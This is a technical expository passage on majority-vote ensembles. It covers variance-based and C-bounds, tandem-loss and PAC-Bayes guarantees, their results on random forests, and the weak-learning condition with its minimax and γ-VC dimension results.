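The bound 2L − D is never below 2L², where L is the voters' average error and D is their average disagreement. On a point that a fraction W of the voters get wrong, two random voters disagree with probability 2W(1 − W). D is the average of this over all points, which is at most 2L(1 − L). For voters with accuracy 0.51, the bound is therefore at least 0.48, barely under their own error of 0.49, although a majority vote of 10,001 such voters would be wrong only 2.3% of the time if they erred independently. Competence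 explains why a vote seldom does harm, but it cannot explain how voters that are barely better than chance become almost perfect together.

The figures of 0.4 and 0.48 explain why the majority is right on every point, although the bound does not use this. With an average error of 0.4, the disagreement can reach 48% only if exactly 40% of the voters are wrong on each point, which leaves a correct majority of 60%.

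## How evenly the correct votes are spread over the points

If every point had the same correct-vote share, that share would be ½ + γ, and the majority vote would make no mistakes however small the edge γ. In practice the share differs from point to point. Its variance over the points, V, measures how much, and V and γ together give an upper limit on the vote's error.

### What random sampling does and does not provide

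Suppose a majority vote uses T classifiers drawn independently at random from a large pool, such as all the trees that a randomised procedure could grow from one training set. If a share s(x) of the pool classifies a fixed point x correctly, then by Hoeffding's inequality the share of correct votes on x differs from s(x) by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²T). For 10,000 voters and ε = 0.02, this bound is about 0.07%. It follows from the random draw alone, so it holds however inaccurate the classifiers are and however similar their mistakes.

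Drawing voters at random does not make s(x) similar at different points. In the earlier spam filter, s(x) stays at 0.9 on spam and 0.3 on ordinary mail. For the majority to be right almost everywhere, s(x) must stay close to its average of ½ + γ, or at least above one half, at almost every point. This is an assumption about the voters, and adding more of them cannot make it true.

The variance of the correct-vote share among T drawn voters is the sum of two terms. The first is V, the variance of s(x) over the points, and the second is the average of s(x)(1 − s(x)) divided by T, which goes to zero as T grows. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) proves the corresponding result for votes over randomised trees, that the forest's error tends to a fixed limit as trees are added. For two classes, this limit is the share of points on which most of the pool is wrong. Breiman uses the theorem to explain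 why forests do not overfit as they grow, but it does not guarantee that the limit is low.

### An error bound from the variance

The point-wise error rate W, the share of voters that are wrong on a point, has mean ½ − γ and variance V. The vote can be wrong only where W is at least one half. Choose any number μ below one half and consider the quantity

((W − μ) / (½ − μ))².

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever W is at least one half. Its mean over all points is therefore at least as large as the share of points where the vote can fail. The mean of (W − μ)² is the variance V plus the square of the distance u = ½ − γ − μ between μ and the mean of W. Since ½ − μ = γ + u, this gives

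error of the vote ≤ (V + u²) / (γ + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = V/γ, and putting that value in gives

error of the vote ≤ V / (V + γ²).

This bound is the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, applied to the event that W exceeds its mean by at least γ. It requires γ to be positive but doesn't require the voters to be independent. If the correct votes are spread evenly over the points, V is zero and so is the bound, whether the voters have accuracy 0.51 or 0.9.

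For the plain vote of A to E in the first table, γ is 0.14 and V is 0.0224, so the bound is 0.53, while the actual error is 0.2. For a very large vote in the spam filter, γ is 0.1 and V is 0.09, so the bound is 0.9, while the actual error is 0.5.

Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues introduced the same bound in 2007, in a form that uses margins, and called it the C-bound. If M₁ is the mean margin and M₂ is the mean squared margin, the C-bound is 1 − M₁²/M₂. The margin is 2s(x) − 1, so its mean is 2γ and its variance is 4V. M₂ is then 4V + 4γ², and

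1 − 4γ² / (4V + 4γ²) = V / (V + γ²).

M₂ equals 1 − 2D, where D is the rate at which two randomly drawn voters disagree, so the bound can also be written using only the average error and D.

V and γ alone cannot give a better bound. Suppose eight voters are each right on six of ten points, for 48 correct votes in total. Eight of the points get five correct votes each, and the other two get four each. The shares of correct votes are then 0.625 and 0.5, so V is 0.0025, and with γ = 0.1 the bound is 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. If ties count as mistakes, the vote is wrong on the two points with four correct votes, so its error rate is exactly 0.2.

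Most votes do better than this worst case. In the pattern of success on ten points, the error is 0.1 but the bound is 0.8, because the one point that no classifier gets right contributes nine tenths of the variance but adds only 0.1 to the error. The bound is also 0.91 for all three of the arrangements from Kuncheva and colleagues that have the same pairwise overlaps, although their errors range from 0.2 to 0.6.

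### Correlated voters

V also equals the covariance between the errors of two voters drawn at random, averaged over all draws, so it measures how much the voters' mistakes overlap. Two voters who err on the same points raise W on those points and lower it elsewhere.

Take T voters with equal weights, each with accuracy ½ + γ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them in whether they are right. Whether a single voter is right is a quantity that takes the values 0 and 1 and has variance ¼ − γ². Each pair has covariance ρ(¼ − γ²). Averaging over all T² ordered pairs, of which T pair a voter with itself, gives

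V = (¼ − γ²) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T).

With very many voters, only the term ρ(¼ − γ²) remains. The bound is small only if this term is far below γ², which requires the correlation ρ to be far below 4γ². That threshold is 0.04 at accuracy 0.6 and 0.0004 at accuracy 0.51. At accuracy 0.51, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% requires a correlation of at most about four in a million.

If the voters were independent, V would be (¼ − γ²)/T. Correlated voters therefore have the same variance as

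T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this effective number of voters never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.05, a thousand voters count for 19.6 and a million for just under 20. The next table gives the results for very many voters with accuracy 0.6. Its last column assumes that the correct-vote shares follow a bell curve over the points, a milder case than the two-valued one in which the bound is exact.

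| Correlation ρ | Effective number of voters | Standard deviation of the correct-vote share | Bound on the error | Error under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.110 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.02 | below one in a billion |

The 2% error in the middle row matches that of 101 independent voters with this accuracy, but adding voters does not remove it. For accuracy 0.51 and a correlation of only 0.01, the error of a vote of any size is at least 42% under a bell-curve approximation, against 49% for a single voter. Correlations this small are hard to achieve, since voters usually share training data. The same holds for agents built on language models, which often share pretraining data and biases, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

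### Breiman's strength and correlation

Breiman had put the same two ingredients into a bound for random forests. He calls the mean margin the strength of the forest, S, which for two classes is 2γ. His bound is

error of the forest ≤ ρ̄(1 − S²) / S²,

where ρ̄ is an average correlation between pairs of trees. The proof starts from the ordinary Chebyshev inequality, by which the error is at most the variance of the margin divided by S². That variance equals ρ̄ times the square of the trees' average standard deviation, and this square is at most the trees' average variance. A single tree's margin on a point is +1 or −1, so its variance is one minus the square of its mean, and on average this is at most 1 − S².

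For equally skilled voters, Breiman's bound is V/γ². It exceeds 1 whenever V is larger than γ², whereas V/(V + γ²) is always below 1. For the three cases in the table above, Breiman's bound is 1.2, 0.24 and 0.024. Breiman expected the bound to be loose but valued it as a guide to design, taking a lower ratio of correlation to squared strength to indicate a better forest.

The correlation in this bound is between whether one tree is right and whether another is. Breiman adds that for labels +1 and −1 it equals the correlation between the trees' predictions, but in general the two differ. Suppose two voters are each right 60% of the time on both of two equally common classes and err independently. Their errors are uncorrelated, but their predictions have correlation 0.04 because both tend to match the label.

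Breiman designed his forests to lower the correlation without losing much strength. They add a second source of randomness to bagging by limiting each tree to a small random selection of the features at every split. He compared the average error of the single trees with the error of the whole forest on 19 datasets. On a vowel-recognition task, the single trees erred on 30.4% of new cases on average and the forest on 3.4%. The figures were 19.8% and 3.5% on a set of handwritten letters, and 33.1% and 24.2% on a diabetes dataset, where the gain was smaller.

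### Building the even spread in

A designer can choose the voters so that their correct votes are spread evenly over the points. Kleinberg's theory of stochastic discrimination takes this approach, and *A Numerical Example on the Principles of Stochastic Discrimination* (Ho, 2003) explains the theory with an example small enough to check by hand.

The theory represents each weak classifier by the set of points it covers, called a weak model, and three conditions on these models matter. A model is enriched if the shares of the two classes that it covers differ at all. A collection of models is uniform if any two points of the same class are equally likely to be covered by a model of a given quality drawn from the collection. Models are projectable if they treat new points as they treat nearby training points.

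Ho takes ten points, five in each class, and uses all 252 sets of five points as models. One hundred of these sets contain three points of the first class and two of the second. Each of these hundred acts as a classifier that predicts the first class for points inside the set and the second class for points outside it, and is right on six of the ten points. Each point of the first class lies inside 60 of the hundred sets, and each point of the second class lies outside 60 of them. Every point therefore gets exactly 60 correct votes, V is zero, and the majority vote is right on all ten points. The voters' errors have an average pairwise correlation of −1/99, which is just enough to cancel the variance that a hundred independent voters would leave.

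Kleinberg's own rule uses all the enriched models, including those that cover a larger share of the second class than of the first. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of the first and second class that a model covers. The model contributes (1 − r₂)/(r₁ − r₂) to a point inside it and −r₂/(r₁ − r₂) to a point outside. By uniformity, a point of the first class lies inside a share r₁ of the models with these values of r₁ and r₂, so their average contribution to it is (r₁ − r₂)/(r₁ − r₂) = 1. For a point of the second class, the average is (r₂ − r₂)/(r₁ − r₂) = 0. As models are added, the averages for the two classes settle at 1 and 0, and a threshold of one half separates them. In Ho's run the classifier was fairly accurate long before it had used all 252 models.

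This works for every way of assigning the ten labels, including a random one, so an even spread of correct votes over the training points is no evidence about new points. Generalisation depends entirely on projectability. In Ho's example, new points lie close to training points and the models are ranges along a line, so each new point gets the label of its nearest training point. That label is correct only if neighbours share a class. Ho describes the practical difficulty as meeting all three conditions at once. Sets chosen freely enough to cover the training points evenly can be so irregular that they are uninformative between those points.

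### The tandem loss

The tandem loss is the probability that two voters, drawn independently with probabilities equal to their weights, are both wrong on the same point. On a point where a share W of the weight is wrong, this probability is W², so the tandem loss is the mean of W² over the points, which equals V + (½ − γ)².

In *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, Masegosa and colleagues use it for a simple error bound. Since 4W² is never negative and is at least 1 wherever W is at least one half,

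error of the vote ≤ 4 × tandem loss.

The tandem bound uses the argument of the variance bound with μ fixed at 0 instead of at its best value, so it is never lower than the C-bound. Unlike the factor-two bound, it accounts for the overlap of mistakes. Suppose ten voters each err on a different tenth of the points. Two random draws are both wrong only if they pick the same voter and it errs, which has probability 0.01. The tandem bound is then 4% and the factor-two bound is 20%, while the vote's actual error is zero.

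The tandem bound is loose for weak voters even when their errors hardly overlap. V cannot be negative, so four times the tandem loss is at least 4(½ − γ)² = (1 − 2γ)². This minimum is 0.64 for voters with accuracy 0.6 and 0.96 for voters with accuracy 0.51, even with unlimited voters and independent errors. The bound can certify an error below 10% only if the average voter's own error is below about 16%. The C-bound, by contrast, tends to zero as the number of independent voters grows, because V does. The tandem bound stays large because it depends on how far W is from zero, and an even spread keeps W close to ½ − γ, which is far from zero for weak voters.

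All three bounds coincide when the tandem loss is half the average error. When the tandem loss is smaller than that, the C-bound is the lowest and the factor-two bound the highest. When it is larger, the factor-two bound is the lowest, as *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Wu, Masegosa and colleagues, 2021) shows. For two classes, the tandem loss equals the average error minus half the disagreement rate, so the bounds coincide when the disagreement rate equals the average error.

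### Estimating the quantities from data

V, γ and the tandem loss are averages over the unknown distribution the examples come from, and a learner can only estimate them from a finite sample. If the learner also uses that sample to choose the weights, the estimates become too favourable. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition by a single trial shot, since among enough poor archers somebody will hit the centre by luck. A guarantee has to account for the amount of selection.

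PAC-Bayes inequalities charge according to how far the chosen weights move from weights fixed in advance. Let u be reference weights set before anybody sees the sample and w the weights finally chosen. Their distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(w‖u) = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/uᵢ),

which is zero if the learner leaves the weights alone and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if it starts from 100 equal weights and puts everything on one voter. For two error rates p and q, let

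kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let L̂ be the weighted average error of the voters on n examples that played no part in building them, and L their true average error. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, all choices of w satisfy

kl(L̂‖L) ≤ (KL(w‖u) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The largest L that satisfies this is the upper limit on the average error. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05, equal weights and a measured average error of 0.10, the limit is 0.14. With all the weight on one of 100 voters and the same measured error, it is 0.152. Doubling either limit gives an upper bound on the vote's error.

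For the tandem loss, the same inequality applies to pairs of voters, and the KL term becomes 2KL(w‖u) because both voters in a pair are drawn according to the chosen weights. But the tandem loss is never larger than the average error, and small values are easier to estimate. The gap between the measured and true values shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the measured value is close to zero, but only in proportion to 1/√n when it is large.

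The C-bound is much harder to estimate. The sample leaves both terms of its denominator, V + γ², uncertain, so a cautious estimate has to assume a low γ and a high V together. Germain and colleagues' *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) turns the C-bound into empirical guarantees and uses the relation 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(p‖q), which gives a rough idea of the sample size that weak voters need. With equal weights, a measured accuracy of 0.51 and δ = 0.05, confirming that the average voter beats chance takes about 45,000 examples. The C-bound covers weak voters in theory, but certifying a low error for them in this way takes far more data.

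### What the bounds give for random forests

Random forests suit these estimates because each tree's resample omits about 37% of the training examples, and we can use these out-of-bag examples to estimate that tree's error. Only about 13% of the examples are out-of-bag for both trees in a pair, so estimates of the tandem loss or the disagreement use a much smaller sample.

Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018), in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, computed the bounds for forests of 100 to 1,000 trees on 14 two-class datasets. With bagging, the factor-two bound was lower than both empirical versions of the C-bound on every dataset where any of them was below 1, and it was below one half on six of the 14. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the forest's test error was 15.2%, the factor-two bound was 42.8%, and the C-bounds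 were 52.5% and 52.0%. Taking account of overlap helps least when the trees are already accurate and make many of the same mistakes, as these did.

They also set aside a quarter of each dataset and tested the finished vote on it. Because the vote is a single fixed classifier, this gives a bound without the factor of two. It was the lowest bound on all 14 datasets, and on Adult it was 16.9% for a forest with a test error of 15.4%. Setting data aside left less for training, and the resulting forests had a higher test error on 11 datasets, the same on two and a lower one on one. The C-bound was lower than the factor-two bound only when the trees were weak and disagreed often, and extra validation examples were available to measure the disagreement.

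Masegosa and colleagues compared the factor-two, tandem and C-bounds on 17 datasets, with 100 trees per forest and 50 repetitions. On one dataset, every bound exceeded 1. On the other 16, the factor-two bound was the lowest on 11 and the tandem bound on five. In each cell of the table below, the left number is the bound calculated as if the measured averages were exact, and the right number is the limit guaranteed with 95% probability.

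| Data | Vote's test error | Factor-two bound | Tandem bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless (faults in electric motors) | 0.001 | 0.044 / 0.054 | 0.013 / 0.028 | 0.012 / 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.031 | 0.373 / 0.396 | 0.307 / 0.359 | 0.299 / 0.517 |
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.417 / 0.452 | 0.486 / 0.579 | 0.478 / 0.888 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 0.030 | 0.351 / 0.454 | 0.199 / 0.437 | 0.152 / above 1 |

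On Splice, the pair of trees with the smallest overlap shared only about 290 omitted examples, and uncertainty in the estimates explains most of the gap between the C-bound and the test error. On MNIST, better estimates would hardly help. Even with exact averages, the C-bound would be nearly ten times the test error, because it must hold for the least favourable distribution of votes with the same γ and V. It also counts a point as a mistake whenever at least half the trees are wrong, although the correct digit can still win if the wrong votes are split among the nine other labels.

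Smaller resamples improve the estimates. When Masegosa and colleagues drew only half as many examples for each tree, each pair of trees had about a third of the data that neither had used. The tandem bound on Splice fell from 43.7% to 35.8%, although the test error rose from 3.0% to 3.4%. For two classes, unlabelled examples can also help, because measuring disagreement requires no labels. As a rule of thumb, the number of unlabelled examples has to exceed the square of the number of labelled ones for this to help.

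### Choosing the weights with a bound

If a bound holds for all weights at once, the weights can be chosen by minimising it. Masegosa and colleagues found that minimising the factor-two bound, which ignores overlap between the trees' mistakes, puts nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees and loses the benefit of errors cancelling out. This raised the test error on MNIST from 3.1% to 16.0%. The error rose on 16 of the 17 datasets, and on the other one every forest was perfect. Minimising the tandem bound, which accounts for the overlap, spread the weight over many trees and gave a test error of 3.2% on MNIST. It lowered the error slightly on five datasets and raised it slightly on most of the rest. Equal weights are hard to beat because the trees in a forest are so similar in quality.

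Wu and colleagues removed the main obstacle to using the C-bound in this way. They keep μ as a free number in the bound derived above, which for a chosen μ reads

error of the vote ≤ (tandem loss − 2μ × average error + μ²) / (½ − μ)².

The denominator now contains nothing that needs estimating, and the best μ gives exactly the C-bound. For random forests, the improvement over the tandem bound was small. With optimised weights, the new bound was lower on only four of 16 datasets, because it requires estimates of two quantities and the tandem bound requires only one.

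Weighting matters more for voters of different kinds. Wu and colleagues combined seven classifiers, including a decision tree, logistic regression and three versions of a method that copies the labels of the nearest training examples. On a letter-recognition dataset, the best single classifier had a test error of 6.7% and the equally weighted vote 6.9%. Minimising the factor-two bound reproduced the best single classifier, while weights from the tandem bound brought the error down to 5.4%. Although the tandem bound chose the better vote, the factor-two bound guaranteed a lower error, 15.9% against 26.8%, and its guarantee was the lowest on all 17 datasets.

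### Later bounds

Wu and colleagues had also bounded a shifted version of the tandem loss, which subtracts μ from each voter's error before multiplying. This product takes only three values, depending on whether both, one or neither of the two voters errs. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, estimate such quantities more sharply by splitting each one into its middle value, an upward part and a downward part. Each part takes only two values, and the kl inequality is nearly as tight as possible for two-valued variables, so their method bounds the parts separately and combines the results.

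One can also draw more than two voters at a time. According to Bastian and colleagues, drawing a larger number N of voters together improves the approximation to the vote's error, but the penalty for choosing the weights grows in proportion to N. They also note that most PAC-Bayes analyses bound a stand-in for the vote's error and do not directly control the gap between the vote's own training error and its generalisation error. Their alternative includes a self-bounding algorithm, which returns a vote together with a guarantee for it.

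*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) starts from an exact relation. Let a be the average of W over the points that the vote gets right, b its average over the points that the vote gets wrong, and L the voters' average error. L is a mixture of a and b in which b has the vote's error as its weight, so

error of the vote = (L − a) / (b − a).

For a very large vote in the spam filter, a is 0.1, b is 0.7 and L is 0.4, which gives the correct error of 0.5. Setting both unknowns to their worst-case values, a = 0 and b = ½, gives the factor-two bound again. Ordinary PAC-Bayes inequalities do not apply to a and b, because each is an average over only part of the points. The framework therefore includes a proof of a conditional version for them, and it combines separate bounds on a, b and L.

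## Classifiers that beat chance under every weighting of the points

A vote over weak classifiers is accurate if their errors are independent or their correct votes are spread evenly over the points, but a learner can seldom arrange either. Boosting instead requires that, for every weighting of a set of examples, some classifier in the base class has an edge of at least γ. This condition does not directly limit how the classifiers' errors are related.

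A weighting gives each example a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to one. A classifier's accuracy under a weighting is the total weight of the examples it labels correctly. The condition is that for every weighting, some classifier beats chance, even when all the weight lies on the examples that most classifiers get wrong. It can be a different classifier for each weighting.

Under every weighting of the examples, some classifier has weighted error at most 1/2 − γ exactly when some weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) used von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem to show that the first condition implies the second.

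### A game between points and classifiers

The game uses a table like the earlier ones, with a row for each classifier, a column for each example, and a 1 wherever the classifier is right. The point player picks a column and the classifier player picks a row, neither knowing the other's choice. The entry where the row and column meet is the score, which the classifier player wants to be high and the point player wants to be low. Both may choose at random. The point player's probabilities then weight the examples, and the classifier player's probabilities are the weights of a vote.

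Suppose the point player must announce a weighting first. The classifier player's best reply is the single classifier with the highest accuracy under that weighting, so the point player chooses the weighting that makes this highest accuracy as low as possible. The weak-learning condition is that the resulting accuracy, a, is at least ½ + γ.

Now suppose the classifier player has to announce the vote's weights first. The expected score on each example is its correct-vote share, and the point player replies with the example whose share is lowest. The classifier player therefore chooses the weights that make the lowest share as high as possible, and b denotes that share. A share s gives a margin of 2s − 1, so some vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example exactly when b is at least ½ + γ.

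The value a is at least b. If every example has a correct-vote share of at least b, the voters' average accuracy is at least b under any weighting of the examples, so at least one voter has accuracy at least b. By the minimax theorem, a and b are equal, so it makes no difference which player moves first.

The harder half has a geometric proof. A vote's margins on the m examples are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. The points for all possible votes form a convex set, because an average of two votes is another vote. The points whose coordinates are all at least 2γ also form a convex set. If no vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example, these two sets do not meet, so a flat surface separates them. That is, there are coefficients c₁, …, c_m for which the sum of cᵢ times the i-th coordinate is lower for every vote than for any point in the other set.

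No coefficient can be negative, because the other set contains lists with arbitrarily large entries, and a negative coefficient on such an entry would push the sum down without limit. Scaled to add up to one, the coefficients are a weighting of the examples. The list whose entries are all 2γ has the sum 2γ, so every classifier has a lower sum, and so an edge below γ under this weighting. The condition therefore fails whenever no such vote exists.

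The argument also covers infinite classes, since m examples allow at most 2^m different rows. Freund and Schapire point out that Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov had used a similar proof for circuits built from weighted votes. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010) describe the result geometrically in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability*. If each classifier's prediction is one coordinate of a point, the condition holds when a flat surface separates the two classes with a positive margin.

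A plain majority vote can label every example correctly with fewer classifiers than the best vote may use. If we draw T classifiers independently, using the best vote's weights as probabilities, each one is right on any given example with probability at least ½ + γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong on that example with probability at most exp(−2γ²T). The chance of a mistake on any of the m examples is then at most m·exp(−2γ²T), which is below 1 when T exceeds ln m/(2γ²), so some draw of T classifiers makes no mistakes. With an edge of 0.01 and a million examples, about 69,000 classifiers are enough. The theorem does not provide the weights, but boosting finds suitable ones by calling a weak learner repeatedly.

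### Six points on a line

Six points lie on a line at positions 1 to 6, with the labels +, +, −, −, + and +. Of the three rules in the class, one always predicts +, one predicts + only below 2.5, and one predicts + only above 4.5. This is the earlier example of three stumps on three points, with each point doubled.

| Rule | x₁ (+) | x₂ (+) | x₃ (−) | x₄ (−) | x₅ (+) | x₆ (+) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
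| Always + | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| + on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| + on the right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Correct-vote share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | |
| Margin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |

Each of the three rules is wrong on a different pair of the six points. Under any weighting, at least one pair has total weight at most one third, so the rule that errs on that pair is at least two thirds accurate. For example, if 90% of the weight lies on the middle pair and 5% on each of the others, the rule "always +" is right only 10% of the time, but the other two are right 95% of the time. The condition therefore holds with γ = 1/6, and the equal vote has a margin of 2γ = 1/3 on every point. No vote over these rules has a margin above 1/3 on all six points, because no rule is right more than two thirds of the time when the points are weighted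 equally.

If we add a seventh example that all three rules get wrong and put all the weight on it, every rule has zero accuracy, so the condition fails for every positive γ. It still fails if we also allow the reverse of each rule. With a quarter of the weight on each of the three pairs and a quarter on the new example, every rule is right on exactly half of the weight, and so is its reverse. The equal vote still labels six of the seven examples correctly, so a vote can be useful when the condition fails, but no vote can be right on all the examples.

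No position on this line produces such an example, because the three rules never all agree. A negative point at position 0 causes a similar problem, though. All three rules give it the same label as x₁, which is positive, so with half the weight on each of these two points, every rule has an accuracy of one half.

The problem here is the class of rules. Replacing "always +" with a stump that predicts + above 0.5 and − below gives each of the seven points two correct votes out of three, so the margin is 1/3 again.

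### How much the condition demands

An average accuracy of 51% is measured under one weighting of the examples, usually equal weights. The weak-learning condition requires some classifier to reach 51% under every weighting. The best weighted vote then has at least 51% of its weight on correct classifiers for each example, so the correct votes cannot be concentrated on easy examples.

In the earlier tables of three voters on ten points, every voter has an accuracy of 0.6, yet neither table meets the condition. In the pattern of failure, equal weights on the six points that the majority gets wrong leave every voter with an accuracy of one third. In the pattern of success, no voter is right on the tenth point. The other nine points have the same structure as the six points on the line, and on them the condition holds with an edge of 1/6.

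The XOR pattern fails too, because no stump has a positive edge when its four corners have equal weights.

In another respect the condition is mild, because it requires only one good classifier per weighting. Nearly all the classifiers in the class may be no better than coin tosses, so an unweighted vote over the whole class could be useless. The learner has to find the good ones and weight them properly.

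### An edge on the sample and an edge on the distribution

Freund and Schapire first state the condition for every distribution over all points, then note that in practice a booster can only put weights on its training examples. Requiring an edge only under every weighting of those examples is a weaker condition.

By definition, a weak learner must be able to beat chance under every weighting of the points. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) defines it as a learner that receives a fixed number of labelled examples from any distribution and, with at least a fixed probability, returns a classifier whose error on that whole distribution is at most ½ − γ.

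A classifier can beat chance under every weighting of the training examples and still predict new points badly. One that stores the training labels and predicts +1 for every other point has an edge of ½ under every such weighting, but its accuracy on new points is the fraction of them labeled +1, which can be zero.

Simple classifiers can also have an edge on the sample alone. For stumps on one feature, if the m training points all have different positions, the condition holds for every labelling, even a random one, with an edge of at least 1/(2m). *Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general test for classes that contain the reverse of each of their classifiers. Every labelling of every finite set of points has some positive edge exactly when the classifiers' predictions on any n points, written as lists of n numbers, span all n dimensions. A positive edge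 on the sample is therefore weak evidence by itself, and its size has to be judged relative to the sample size.

The corners of the XOR square fail this test because the stumps' predictions on them span only three dimensions, but shifting two corners slightly sideways makes them pass. If the lower left and upper right corners are positive, moving the upper left corner slightly right and the lower right corner slightly left puts the labels in the order +, −, −, + from left to right. Three stumps on the horizontal feature then give every point a margin of 1/3. If the shifts are measurement errors, new points near the same corners will be shifted differently. The best edge then falls towards zero as the sample grows, because no stump does much better than chance on the corners as a whole.

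Even when the stronger claim is true, a learner that sees only a sample may not get the full edge. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) extends the three-piece pattern to the whole line, with any distribution of points over it. Some stump always has an error of at most 1/3, for the same reason as in the six-point example. A learner that picks the stump with the fewest mistakes on a large enough sample is guaranteed, with high probability, an error of at most 5/12, so the guaranteed edge falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

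Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also show that weak learning in this sense is no easier than strong learning if computing time does not matter. Both are possible exactly when the class of target rules has finite VC dimension. A weak learner's only possible advantage is that it may run much faster.

The claim about the sample can be checked. A vote with a margin of 2γ on every example proves it, and a weighting under which no classifier has an edge of γ refutes it. For stumps, the fast search along each feature shows whether any stump has that edge under a given weighting. Alon and colleagues point out that the claim about the sample, though weaker, is enough for guarantees about new examples. Their results assume that the base classifiers come from a class of limited VC dimension, which rules out classifiers that just store the labels.

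### What votes with a given margin can represent

With enough voters, even very simple classifiers can represent complicated rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a weighted vote over T stumps on one feature can produce every labelling of the line with at most T pieces. Requiring a minimum edge over chance limits which labellings are possible, however many stumps vote.

Alon and colleagues measure the limit with the γ-VC dimension. For a class of base classifiers, it is the largest number n for which some set of n points meets the weak-learning condition with edge γ under all 2^n possible labellings. By the minimax theorem, this means that for every labelling some weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on all n points. When γ is ½, a single classifier has to be right everywhere, and the definition reduces to the ordinary VC dimension. (Both papers on the subject use the symbol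 γ for twice the edge, which changes only the constants below.)

For stumps on one feature, the γ-VC dimension at an edge of 0.01 is 50, while the ordinary VC dimension is 2. If 51 points have alternating labels and equal weights, no stump is right on more than 26 of them. That is 50.98%, less than the 51% needed for an edge of 0.01. On 50 points, every labelling can be produced by an equal vote over at most 49 stumps, with each point getting at least one more correct vote than wrong ones. The margin is then at least 1/49, just above the required 0.02.

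For any class of VC dimension d, the γ-VC dimension is at most of order d/γ². Alon and colleagues proved a slightly weaker bound by counting labellings. If a set of n points meets the condition under every labelling, then by the random-draw argument above, a plain vote over about ln n/(2γ²) classifiers produces each labelling. A class of VC dimension d has at most (en/d)^d different rows on n points, so votes over T classifiers produce at most (en/d)^(dT) labellings. This number must be at least 2^n because the votes produce every labelling, so n is at most of order d/γ², apart from logarithmic factors.

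Da Cunha and colleagues later removed the logarithmic factors with a shorter argument. They give the n points equal weights and label each one by a fair coin toss. If the condition holds for every labelling, the best edge in the class is always at least γ, so its average is too. A single classifier chosen in advance would have an edge of only about 1/√n in size, by luck. A classical result of learning theory limits the average best edge to a constant times √(d/n). Hence γ is at most of order √(d/n), and n is at most of order d/γ². On much larger samples, random labels almost never allow an edge of γ.

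Da Cunha and colleagues prove that some classes reach this limit. For every d above a constant times log(1/γ), there is a class with VC dimension at most d and γ-VC dimension of order d/γ². Their proof uses a random construction, and the classes people boost in practice can be far less expressive. The table gives orders of magnitude without constants.

| Base classifiers | γ-VC dimension |
|---|---|
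| Any class of VC dimension d | at most d/γ² |
| Stumps on one feature | 1/γ |
| Stumps on k features, k up to 1/γ² | √k/γ, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Stumps on more than 1/γ² features | between 1/γ² and (log k)/γ² |
| Straight lines dividing the plane | 1/γ^(4/3) |
| Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes | 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors |

Halving the edge thus roughly doubles the number of points for stumps on a fixed set of features, multiplies it by about 2.5 for lines in the plane, and can quadruple it in the worst case. Alon and colleagues proved the result for lines. For stumps on k features, they proved an upper bound of order k/γ and a lower bound of order 1/γ, which left open how the number of points depends on k.

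Da Cunha and colleagues closed most of that gap using discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can divide points into two groups. Sorting n points by each of k features gives k lists, and a stump splits one of these lists into a beginning and an end. By a known theorem, the points can be labelled so that, in every stretch of every list, the numbers of positive and negative points differ by at most order √k·log n. If the points have equal weights, any stump's correct answers then outnumber its wrong ones by at most that order. An edge of γ means that correct answers outnumber wrong ones by at least 2γn, so n is at most of order √k/γ, up to a logarithmic factor.

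The matching lower limit comes from arranging the points in blocks built from Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1 and −1 whose rows are orthogonal. For any labels and weights, some block has a large enough share of the weight, and some row of that block agrees with the labels well enough, that a stump on the corresponding feature has the required edge.

The ordinary VC dimension of stumps understates what extra features add to a vote. Going from 100 features to 400 barely raises the VC dimension but roughly doubles the number of points on which votes with a given margin can produce every labelling. The general limit on that number is too high. For 100 features and an edge of 0.01, √k/γ is 1,000, while (log k)/γ² is about 46,000.

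## How boosting builds the vote

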